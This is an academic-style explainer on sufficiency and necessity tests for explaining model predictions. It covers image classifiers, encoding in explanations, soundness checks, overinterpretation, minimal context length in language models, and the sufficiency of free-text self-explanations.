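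The number of subsets is itself informative. Kawano and colleagues counted the subsets for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, without using the true labels, and then checked how often the predictions were right.

| Subsets found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

A prediction with only one sufficient subset was right about half the time. An explanation that shows a single subset hides whether the prediction has one or several. Each subset counted would have been enough on a plain background, but the model may not use all of them when given the full picture.

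A search for subsets that don't overlap can also miss some sufficient ones. Greg, the college applicant, has two sufficient pairs that both include the entrance exam. Hiding one pair also hides the exam, so the search never finds the other pair. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to recover all minimal solutions, including overlapping ones, but its solutions are parts of a network rather than parts of an input.

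### Using necessity to separate the survivors

One way to choose among subsets that pass is to hide each in turn and measure how much the prediction degrades. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that classifies recordings over time. Three explanation methods each selected half of a recording. All three selections preserved the prediction, but hiding them had very different effects.

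| Method | Loss of confidence when its selection is hidden |
|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.001 |
| TimeX++ | 0.514 |
| TimePNS | 0.740 |

TimeX's selection was enough for the prediction, but so was the other half of the recording. Ma and colleagues, who developed TimePNS, chose this recording to illustrate its advantage. They also compared the positions selected only by TimePNS with those selected only by a rival method. In five of six comparisons, hiding TimePNS's positions usually had the larger effect on confident predictions.

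Necessity is less helpful for choosing between surviving subsets that don't overlap, since hiding one leaves the other visible, unless adding more of the input can break sufficiency. Ma and colleagues describe a model that detects heart attacks from two patterns in a heart trace, either of which is enough alone. Hiding one pattern changes the diagnosis, but hiding the other doesn't. For the diagnosis to change, the remaining pattern must stop being enough when the rest of the trace is also visible.

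### Combining sufficiency and necessity

Instead of testing necessity afterwards, Bharti, Yi and Sulam build it into the choice. Let $\Delta_{suf}$ be the distance between the original output and the output with the subset kept. Let $\Delta_{nec}$ be the distance between the output with the subset hidden and the output with everything hidden. They look for the subset within a maximum size that minimises

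$$\Delta_{uni} = \alpha\,\Delta_{suf} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{nec},$$

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and with α = 0 only necessity does.

The longer review calls the acting superb and the film a masterpiece. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full review and 0.40 with everything hidden.

| Candidate | $p$ when kept | $p$ when hidden | $\Delta_{suf}$ | $\Delta_{nec}$ | $\Delta_{uni}$ with α = ½ |
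|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {superb} | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.245 |
| {masterpiece} | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.255 |
| {superb, masterpiece} | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Each word is sufficient on its own at ε = 0.05 and neither is necessary, so the smallest-subset rule gives no good reason to choose one over the other. The combined score is much better for the pair than for either word alone.

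A low combined score guarantees both properties. Neither distance can be negative, so if $\Delta_{uni}$ is ε, then $\alpha\,\Delta_{suf}$ and $(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{nec}$ are each at most ε. This gives

$$\Delta_{suf} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \Delta_{nec} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}.$$

Each distance is at most twice the combined score when α = ½. Raising α to 0.9 loosens the limit on $\Delta_{nec}$ to ten times the combined score, so a low combined score can guarantee little about necessity.

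Bharti, Yi and Sulam also prove a limit on how large a combined explanation needs to be. Suppose the best sufficient subset has $\tau_1$ parts and the best necessary subset has $\tau_2$. If each keeps its property when any other parts are added, their union has both properties. If ε is also small enough, the two subsets share at least one part, so the union has fewer than $\tau_1+\tau_2$ parts. In the review, the sufficient subset has one word and the necessary subset has two, so a combined explanation needs only two words.

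Equal weights have a further justification from game theory. The *Shapley value* divides a payoff among players according to what each adds, averaged over the orders in which they could join. Treat the subset and the rest of the input as two players, and let the payoff be how much closer the output gets to the original. The subset's share is then at least

$$\rho_0 - \Delta_{uni},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distance between the original output and the output with everything hidden, and α is ½. For the review, $\rho_0$ is 0.50, so "superb" and "masterpiece" together earn at least 0.485 of it. Minimising the combined score therefore maximises the subset's guaranteed share of the credit.

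### Brain scans and smiling faces

Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested the idea on a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. They fitted soft masks with α set to 1, ½ and 0 to find subsets that were sufficient, both sufficient and necessary, and necessary, respectively. In the scans they show, the sufficient subsets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. In one scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient subset covered only the left side. The necessary subsets included at least part of every haemorrhage, because the model could still detect bleeding if one remained visible.

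A doctor who took the sufficient subset for a map of all the bleeding would miss some of it. The subset still correctly shows evidence that is enough for the prediction, because the model can predict bleeding from one haemorrhage. Across 20 scans, the combined subsets were both sufficient and necessary, but they were larger. Existing methods, including Integrated Gradients, often found sufficient subsets, but none reliably found necessary ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new masks because the researchers optimised them for the properties they were measuring.

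Their other image experiment used a model that decides whether a celebrity is smiling. The sufficient subset was just the smile. When the researchers hid it and had a generator fill the gap, the generated faces still smiled, because the rest of the face showed signs of a smile. The necessary subset added mainly the dimples and eyes. When they hid those too, half of the generated faces no longer smiled, and the model's prediction changed accordingly.

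This result depends on the fill-in rule. A realistic generator restores the smile from the eyes and dimples, so the mouth looks unnecessary even if the model uses nothing else. If a grey patch covers the mouth instead, the same model might change its prediction. Necessity here measures whether the smile can be inferred from the rest of the face, which is different from whether the model uses the rest of the face.

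The choice of α, the weight given to sufficiency, can matter as much as the fill-in rule. On census data from California, the researchers explained a model that predicts from ten features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They chose the best three, six or nine features for each of 100 people while raising α from 0 to 1. With a limit of three, the selection changed steadily as α rose, but with a limit of six, most of the change came as soon as α was above 0. Two researchers with the same model, person and size limit could therefore report different features if they chose different values of α.

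## Can a subset pass the test without explaining the prediction?

A subset can pass the sufficiency test and still be a bad explanation. The choice of which parts to show can reveal the answer. A mask can make a model confident in a class to which it gave almost no probability before masking, and a few dozen pixels that mean nothing to people can be enough for the model to reach 99% confidence. Unfamiliar masked inputs contribute to some of these failures but don't account for all of them.

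### When the choice of parts gives away the answer

Suppose a program explains diagnoses by showing the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour whenever a cold is likely. Neither fact is evidence about the lungs, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which fact is shown. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives this example of what it calls *encoding*. Encoding also happens by accident. The paper cites a 2021 study in which some methods trained to explain handwritten digits showed only a black background pixel, which was enough to predict the digit more than 90% of the time.

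Their definition uses conditional dependence. Let $y$ be the label, and let $E_S$ be 1 when the explanation method chooses exactly the subset $S$ and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for some subsets and values that it actually shows,

$$y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S.$$

Even after we know the values in the subset, learning that the method selected them changes the probabilities of the label. To explain a model rather than the data, we draw the label $y$ from the model's output distribution.

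Their worked example has three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When $c$ = 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c$ = 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $a$ when $c$ = 1 and $b$ when $c$ = 0, but never $c$ itself. Suppose it shows $a$ = 1. Half of all inputs with $a$ = 1 have $c$ = 0, and for those $a$ is irrelevant, so the value alone gives

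$$P(y=1 \mid a=1) = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.70.$$

But the method shows $a$ only when $c$ = 1, so

$$P(y=1 \mid a=1,\ a \text{ chosen}) = 0.90.$$

The extra 0.20 comes from $c$. Although $c$ decides which bit counts, a reader who sees only $a$ could conclude that $c$ doesn't matter.

Whether this code improves a subset's score depends on how the test treats hidden parts of the input. Take a model that outputs exactly these probabilities, and the input $a$ = 1, $b$ = 0, $c$ = 1. If we keep $a$ and draw the other bits at random, the average output is 0.70, so the distance from full confidence is 0.30, compared with 0.10 for the full input. The code does not reduce the distance in this test. If we instead train a new classifier on the masked inputs, it can learn that a visible $a$ means $c$ = 1, and the distance falls to 0.10.

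Random fill-ins solve only part of the problem. The distance is 0.70 with $b$ alone and 0.50 with $c$ alone, so a rule that allows only one bit still selects $a$ and leaves out $c$.

### Which scores detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues say that a score *weakly* detects encoding if no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score, and *strongly* detects it if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

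ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, does neither. In the three-bit example, removing the chosen bit leaves $c$ and the irrelevant bit, and a new model trained on these predicts no better than chance. ROAR scores this as a perfect result. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the chosen parts instead of masking them.

A third score, EVAL-X, is the average log-probability of the label given only the values shown. For the three-bit example, it gives the following results.

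| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit that $c$ makes relevant | No | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Only the bit that $c$ makes relevant | Yes | −0.441 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.693 | −0.693 |

An explanation that doesn't encode gets the best EVAL-X score, so EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. It isn't a strong detector, because the encoding explanation scores better than both constant explanations, which don't encode.

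Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty and call the result STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S)\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for explanations that don't encode. In the example it is 0.102, and multiplying by α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, gives a penalty of about 2.04.

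Explanations that don't encode always score at least minus the entropy of the label, which is −0.693 when two labels are equally likely, so a lower score indicates encoding. An α of 2.5 would be enough to push the example below that threshold, but an explanation that leaks less information needs a larger α, so no single value is certain to detect every case. Researchers also have to estimate all these probabilities with trained models, and a large α magnifies errors in the estimates until an explanation that doesn't encode can look like one that does.

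### Encoding in practice

Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment and the words it was based on, and explicitly told it to include every word it had used in making the selection.

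The explanations scored −2.78, far below the line at −0.69. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so. The experiment shows that the score can detect encoding, but because the reviews all followed a template, it doesn't show how common encoding is in ordinary text.

Limiting the size of the subset can also cause encoding. REAL-X trains one network to predict from random subsets of features, then trains another to select features. When Puli and colleagues allowed it to select only one of four image patches, it always selected the animal that set the label and left out the coloured patch that determined which animal counted.

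Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, found no such problem when REAL-X could choose how many features to show. They study methods that train the selector and the predictor together, where the selector can use a fixed fill-in value to signal the answer to the predictor. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only at 25°C or above. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day by setting it to 0, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. Predictions stay perfect, but the explanation omits the only relevant feature on every warm day.

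In artificial datasets where one feature determines which others matter, joint training can provably hide that feature half the time without reducing accuracy. INVASE, a method from 2018, identified the feature in about 51% of cases. Hide&Seek, which replaces hidden values with random draws, identified it in a median of 100% of cases.

The proof that drawing values for the hidden features prevents leakage assumes that those values are realistic given the visible features, but Hide&Seek draws each feature separately. A predictor could learn to detect impossible combinations, though the method still found the deciding feature more than 99% of the time when features were strongly correlated. But preventing leakage doesn't make a selection accurate. On real credit-card records with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected in these switching tasks were irrelevant.

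*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* also trains its mask generator and classifier together. The noise that fills the masked areas still looks different from a photograph, so the classifier could learn to predict the class from the mask's shape. High accuracy on the masked images doesn't rule this out.

### Masks that make a wrong label convincing

Encoding usually requires a predictor that has learned the code. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, showed that masks can also mislead an ordinary classifier that nobody has retrained, even though every visible pixel comes from the original picture. For one picture, their classifier gave "ship" a probability of at least 0.99 and "cat" at most 0.00001. When they fitted a mask for "cat" to that picture and revealed pixels in the order of the mask,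 the average probability of "cat" rose to 0.18. For a picture of a bird, a mask for "frog" reached 0.71.

Suppose a linear model has four features that contribute +3, +2, −1 and −1, and it answers "yes" when the total is above 0. The full total is 3, so the answer is "yes". Keeping only the two negative features gives −2, so the answer becomes "no". A search that can choose any features can find one subset that gives "yes" and another that gives "no".

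Gupta and colleagues borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove a false one. A sufficiency test checks only completeness, because it asks whether a mask can justify the model's own answer. Soundness requires that the same method can't produce a convincing mask for a label the model rejects. For each label, let $f$ be its probability on the full image and $g$ its average probability as the mask reveals more pixels. Then

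$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g}{f}, 1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f}{g}, 1\right).$$

Small minimum values keep labels with almost no probability from dominating. The researchers take the worst label for each image and average over images.

To improve soundness, they fit the mask at a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction, enlarge it, and add the same kind of smoothness penalty as other soft-mask methods. During fitting, they also fill the hidden area with pixels from another photograph, so the visible part has to support the prediction despite that photograph's content. The table gives results for 1,000 images in ten classes.

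| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, strong smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Low resolution, penalty a tenth as strong | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full resolution, strong smoothness penalty | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Smoothing masks greatly improves their soundness and reduces their completeness very little. Researchers had previously justified smoothing by saying it makes masks look better to people. Smoothing doesn't fully solve the problem, since the cat and frog masks were already made with a smoothness penalty.

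A high soundness score is weak evidence by itself. A random ranking scores 0.69 because it gives weak support to every label. A method can also score well by returning the same mask whichever label it has to justify, and Gupta and colleagues found that one of the best-scoring competing methods did this. They recommend using the two scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

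Soundness can also be low when the evidence is real. In the film review, the model might give "negative" a probability of 0.70 from "plot drags" alone, but only 0.05 from the full review. The soundness would be about 0.07, even though the words are real criticism that the praise outweighs. Low soundness shows that a passing subset isn't enough to determine what the model predicts from the whole input. A researcher can apply the check to a test with a fixed ε by repeating the search with other classes as targets. If equally small subsets pass for classes the model didn't predict, passing is weak evidence about why the model made its prediction.

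When a model is undecided between two labels, we should expect to find a convincing mask for each. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a model shown a picture of a sundae gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for each label covered less than 2% of the picture, one on the white scoop and the other on the brown sauce.

### Training a classifier against a dishonest selector

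Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, build soundness into the classifier. Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and islands. A selector could show only the sea for boats and only the sky for islands, and a classifier trained with it would learn to predict "boat" from sea and "island" from sky.

Their setup adds a second selector, Morgana, which tries to make the classifier, Arthur, name the wrong class. If Arthur treats sky as a sign of an island, Morgana can show it the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the feature and may answer "don't know", so its best response is to stop relying on sea and sky. The honest selector, Merlin, then has to show a feature that distinguishes the classes.

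Wäldchen and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-class problems. If Arthur can choose a strategy that fails on at most a share $\epsilon_M$ of the data, even against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset containing at least $1-\epsilon_M$ of the data.

The guarantee covers only that part, and the paper gives an example of why this matters. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows fish for the first class and fruit for the second, Arthur gets only two of the 14 pictures wrong. But each particular fish appears once in each class, so on the full data it predicts the class no better than a coin toss. The method also requires training a new classifier, so it can't check an explanation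 of an existing one.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection ranked highest in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024. They asked four people to classify 100 of the resulting images.

| Classifier | Full images | Best 5% of pixels | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, trained on full images | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
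| ResNet20, retrained on the same kind of subset | – | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | – |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so people got almost no information from the pixels, although the network lost no accuracy when it was given only these pixels. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

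One reading is that the test has failed, because subsets that nobody can interpret explain little, and these seem to depend on chance features of one network. A ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, reached 25.8% on the same subsets, and two networks with other designs scored below 30%.

Alternatively, the test may have correctly exposed a bad model. On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels for "pizza" were mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "street sign" were in the sky. Anyone planning to use such a classifier in a car needs to know this. Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful method should return nonsensical regions if the model relies on them, and that methods which favour sensible-looking regions can hide the problem.

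Carter and colleagues' main evidence that the pixels carry real signals is that the retrained network reached 92.5% accuracy on new images. Encoding could also explain this result. Backward selection chose each image's pixels using the class that the original network had predicted, so the pixels' positions could reveal that prediction, which was usually right, and a new network could learn to read it. Carter and colleagues got similar results when they selected pixels with one network design and retrained another, but encoding would produce that result too. The 50.3% accuracy with random pixels is better evidence, because random positions can't reveal the label. It shows that a few scattered pixels carry some real information, though far less than 92.5% would suggest.

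The second reading is right about what the test measures. The network does give near-certain answers to almost blank images, which is a defect. But this doesn't show that the same pixels produced its answer to the full image, where it had 20 times as many pixels to use.

Carter and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the problem, as did randomly dropping 20% of the pixels in training and testing. Both methods made the sufficient subsets larger. Dropping pixels also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one percentage point.

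Subset size is not a dependable sign of bad evidence, because studies disagree about whether wrong predictions have smaller subsets. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite in all 15 ImageNet classifiers they compared. In one classifier, the average subset covered 7.5% of the image for correct predictions and 12.2% for wrong ones. The two studies used different search methods, and Carter and colleagues required the subset to keep the model's confidence high, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the label stay the same.

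The search method also affects how strange the selected pixels look. Kelly and colleagues used ReX, which narrows down whole regions instead of removing one pixel at a time, and they cite earlier findings that its subsets almost always overlap the object as people outline it. The subsets could still be in different places for different models. For one picture of a seashell, most of the subsets they show were near the top of the shell, but the one for ResNet152 was in a different part of the picture.

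### Testing the subset on another model

Testing a subset on a second model can reveal a quirk of the first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* runs this test in both directions with its mask-fitting method, SEAMS. The paper fits masks to each of two ImageNet models, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, keeps the top 10% of pixels, and fills in the rest by blending neighbouring visible pixels. The table gives the average probability of the target class over 100 images that both models classify correctly.

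| Pixels kept | Tested on ViT-S/16 | Tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask fitted to ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask fitted to ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Integrated Gradients for ViT-S/16 | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The masks fitted to ViT-S/16 lost only about five points on a model with a very different design, far less than in the collapse that Carter and colleagues saw. A flaw peculiar to the first model's weights could hardly make the masks work on the second, so the transfer suggests that the pixels contain real evidence for the class, which more than one model can use.

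The random pixels do surprisingly well because the fill-in rule blends between scattered pixels and so reconstructs a rough version of the whole picture. This makes them a demanding comparison rather than a minimum. Even the SEAMS masks are far from sufficient by a strict standard, since their average probability of 58.8% is a total variation distance of 0.41 from full confidence.

Transfer doesn't prove that the first model relied on those pixels. They can be enough for both models even if the first normally uses something else in the full picture. In the table, masks fitted to ConvNeXt-Tiny did at least as well on ViT-S/16 as that model's own masks, at 60.3% against 58.8%. Yet in a separate comparison, masks for the two models shared only about 13% of the area they covered together, compared with about 60% for repeated fits to the same model. Two very different sets of pixels can therefore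 work equally well, and the score doesn't show which one the model used.

Models trained on the same photographs may rely on the same misleading cues. If street signs usually appear against the sky in those photographs, two models may both rely on sky pixels to recognize the signs, and those pixels could transfer perfectly between them. Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because one model may use real evidence that the other never learned to use.

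Two further checks help separate the subset's effect from other influences. In the first, the researchers replaced all the model's weights with random values and fitted the masks again. The new masks shared only 4% of their combined area with the originals, so SEAMS isn't simply tracing edges in the picture. In the second, the researchers changed what filled the hidden area. For ten images, the average probability of the target class was 0.93 with a blurred copy of the picture and 0.68 with plain grey. For one picture of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34, so most of the model's confidence depended on the blurred surroundings as well as the pixels in the mask.

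## How is the test applied to language models?

A language model's output distribution covers every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and several tokens may continue a text equally well. Suppose a story so far ends with "Anna borrowed a ladder from her". Given the whole story, the model assigns 0.45 to "neighbour", 0.35 to "friend" and 0.20 to all other tokens together (invented numbers). If the target distribution puts all its probability on "neighbour", the total variation distance is 0.55 even with nothing hidden. The whole story then fails the test for any ε below 0.55, although the model has plenty of evidence, because the sentence has more than one good ending.

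One remedy is to treat all the acceptable tokens as a single class. "Neighbour" and "friend" have a combined probability of 0.80, which gives a distance of 0.20, but someone has to decide which tokens are acceptable. The other remedy is to use the original output as the target. If the last ten words alone give 0.40 to "neighbour", 0.42 to "friend" and 0.18 to all other tokens, their distance from the original output is 0.07. They pass at ε = 0.10 even though "friend" is now the top token. Grouping the other tokens can hide differences among them, so the true distance is at least 0.07.

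### From one token to a whole answer

When the output is a whole text, the test has to combine many steps. A model's probability for an answer of $T$ tokens is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. With full confidence in that answer as the target,

$$TV = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad -\ln p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_t.$$

If every token has a probability of 0.98, the total variation distance is 0.18 for a ten-token answer and 0.64 for a fifty-token one. A fixed ε is therefore much stricter for long answers. Dividing the sum of $-\ln p_t$ by $T$ removes this effect, but the average can stay low even when an important token is improbable. Suppose 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one more, the word "not", has a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.07, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.93. Yet the model would probably have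 left out "not", which reverses the meaning.

For the original output, KL divergence has a convenient property. Let $P$ be the distribution over whole answers given the full input, and $Q$ the one given the masked input. Then

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\big[KL(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to step $t$. A researcher can let the model answer from the full input, compare the two next-token distributions at every step, and add up the divergences. Averaging these sums over many answers estimates the total. With total variation distance, the same sum gives only an upper limit.

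At each step the model also sees the earlier tokens of the answer, which can be enough to predict the next one. Once "New" is visible, "York" may be nearly certain whatever part of the prompt is hidden. A low average distance over a long answer can therefore come from tokens that were predictable from earlier parts of the answer.

Some methods score parts of the input instead of applying a pass-or-fail test. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed MExGen, which scores parts of a document by their influence on a generated summary or answer. These scores can help identify parts that may be sufficient, but each candidate must still be tested separately.

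### The shortest recent context

*Short-Context Dominance*, by Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, tests how much of the preceding text is sufficient for a model to predict each token in ordinary text. The researchers start with the last 32 tokens and lengthen the visible stretch until the model's top token is the one that actually comes next and leads the runner-up by at least 0.2 in probability. They call this length the *minimal context length*, or MCL. An attention mask hides everything earlier, and the visible tokens keep their original positions.

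A lead of 0.2 is a loose requirement. A correct token with a probability of at least 0.6 always has this lead, but with a large vocabulary, a correct token with a probability barely above 0.2 can have it too. The output distribution for a passing context can therefore be almost 0.8 in total variation distance from one that gives the correct token probability 1.

The study used three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. Three datasets contained short documents (Reddit stories, news and Wikipedia articles), cut to their first 1,000 tokens, and three contained long documents (US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters) of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The researchers sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents per dataset.

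According to the paper's abstract, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens for 75–80% of sequences. The results section gives about 80–90% for 32 to 96 tokens. Most sequences also needed only short contexts in seven languages besides English, in medical and mathematical texts, and in computer code. Tokens in adjectives and adverbs needed long contexts slightly more often than those in nouns and verbs.

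These shares cover only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. The filter excludes the model's mistakes, but it probably also leaves a higher proportion of easy tokens, such as "of" after "in spite", so the share for all tokens could be lower.

### Matching the full-context distribution

Under the MCL, a context is sufficient only if it leads the model to predict the token that the author wrote. If the last 50 words lead the model to predict "friend" and the author wrote "neighbour", the context fails. Vakilian and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the *distributionally aware* minimal context length (DaMCL). It is the length of the shortest recent context whose next-token distribution is within Jensen–Shannon distance ε of the full-context distribution. This distance is the square root of the divergence defined earlier.

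The test compares the output distributions after applying a *decoding strategy*, the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 0.9, then samples from them.

The researchers tried two tolerances, 0.2 and 0.1. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √2 times the Jensen–Shannon distance, so the probability of any token or group of tokens can change by at most about 0.28 at the looser tolerance and 0.14 at the stricter one.

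With ε = 0.2, most cases still needed only a short context, though this tendency was weaker than with the MCL. With ε = 0.1, the required lengths were more spread out, and in places their distribution was U-shaped, with many cases needing either very little context or nearly all of it. The U shape came mainly from short sequences of up to 200 tokens, which often needed their full length. Long documents rarely did.

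Short contexts dominated at both tolerances only under greedy decoding, which puts all the probability on one token. The distance is therefore 0 if the top token stays the same and about 0.83 if it changes, so both tolerances give the same result. Under nucleus sampling and other strategies that keep several tokens, small shifts in probability also affect the distance.

The next table gives the share of cases that a short context resolved for LLaMA-3. The paper doesn't state which ε it used for the last column.

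| Text | Context allowed | MCL | DaMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.19% | 36.36% |
| News | 64 tokens | 80.52% | 45.43% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78.15% | 31.65% |

A few dozen words are usually enough to predict the right token, but in most of these cases they are not enough to closely match the model's output distribution on the full input. Earlier text often changes which other tokens are likely without changing the most likely one.

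To check that the distance tracks a real need for context, the researchers asked models questions whose answers they had placed either within the last 32 tokens or far earlier. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the outputs on the last 32 tokens and on the full text. For Mistral, the distance was mostly 0.4 or less when the answer was nearby and 0.7 or more when it was far away. On ordinary text, a threshold of 0.6 caught 80–90% of the cases that needed long context and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. That threshold is far looser than a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.2, at which some contexts that contain the answer may fail the test.

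The researchers also used the distance to improve answers about long texts. When it was large, they raised the probability of tokens that were more likely given the full text than given only the last 32 tokens. Answers improved for all four models they tried.

Both context lengths cover only unbroken stretches that end at the current token. Suppose the model needs the last 20 tokens and a name that appeared 3,000 tokens earlier. A subset of a few dozen tokens might be sufficient, but the shortest stretch that passes the test has about 3,000. A short MCL shows that a small sufficient subset exists, but a long one shows only that the most recent tokens aren't sufficient by themselves. Finding scattered evidence requires the search methods used for other inputs, and their results can be compared fairly only if each method keeps the same amount of text.

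### Explanations in free text

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences, and then there is nothing to mask. "The reviewer admired the cast" is not a subset of the words in the film review. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend sufficiency to such explanations by changing what the test holds fixed. For a subset of features, the test considers other inputs with the same selected features. For a written explanation, it considers other inputs that could have the same explanation. If $e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$ and $f$ is the model's output distribution, the explanation is sufficient when

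$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid e(X) = e(x)\big].$$

The average depends on how likely each of those inputs is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the model's output can vary while the explanation stays fixed, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.90 risk of respiratory failure, and the explanation is that she is over 70 and short of breath. The model also gives 0.90 to every heart patient who fits this description, but only 0.40 to asthma patients who fit it. In a heart clinic, the average for matching patients is 0.90, so the distance is zero and the explanation is sufficient. In a hospital where half of the matching patients have asthma, the average is 0.65 and the distance is 0.25. The model and the explanation are the same in both places, so the difference comes from the mix of patients.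 An explanation avoids this problem only if the model gives the same output for every input that matches it, just as a sufficient reason guarantees the same label.

A researcher therefore has to choose a distribution of inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply it. Their test, *self-consistent sufficiency*, works as follows:

1. Give the model the original input and record its output.
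2. Ask the model to explain that output.
3. Give the model the explanation and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
4. Run the model on each alternative input with the original task prompt.
5. Compare the new output distributions with the original one.

The model writes its own fill-ins, which play the same role as those in the earlier tests. For example, it might label a review positive and explain that the reviewer admired the cast. It might then write a new review that praises the actors and condemns everything else. If it labels the new review negative, its explanation left out something that mattered to the original label.

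This setting favours the model, because the alternatives reflect its own estimate of which inputs would fit. Nguyen and colleagues still found that the explanations were generally insufficient. Where older tests apply, their score, SCSuff, agreed with them. Those tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it, so a researcher has to guess in advance what the explanation might omit. SCSuff doesn't require that guess. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token, which might help developers detect insufficient explanations.

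Larger and more accurate models did little better, and the correlation with output entropy was also weak. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation with size or accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but it used a different test. It asked models to explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would change, and then checked whether it did. The two results are compatible because an edit that flips the answer is evidence of what the prediction depended on, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency.

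A high SCSuff score also needs careful interpretation, because an explanation can get one while revealing little about what drove the prediction. An explanation that merely restates the answer, such as "this is a favourable review", could lead the model to write other favourable reviews and label them all positive. One that copies most of the input could also score highly, for the same reason that a very large subset does.

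Some of the measured distance may also come from rewriting the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs on repeated runs of the same input, and that removing a comma can change its answer. Running the original input again, along with harmless rewordings of it, would show how much distance to expect when nothing important has changed.

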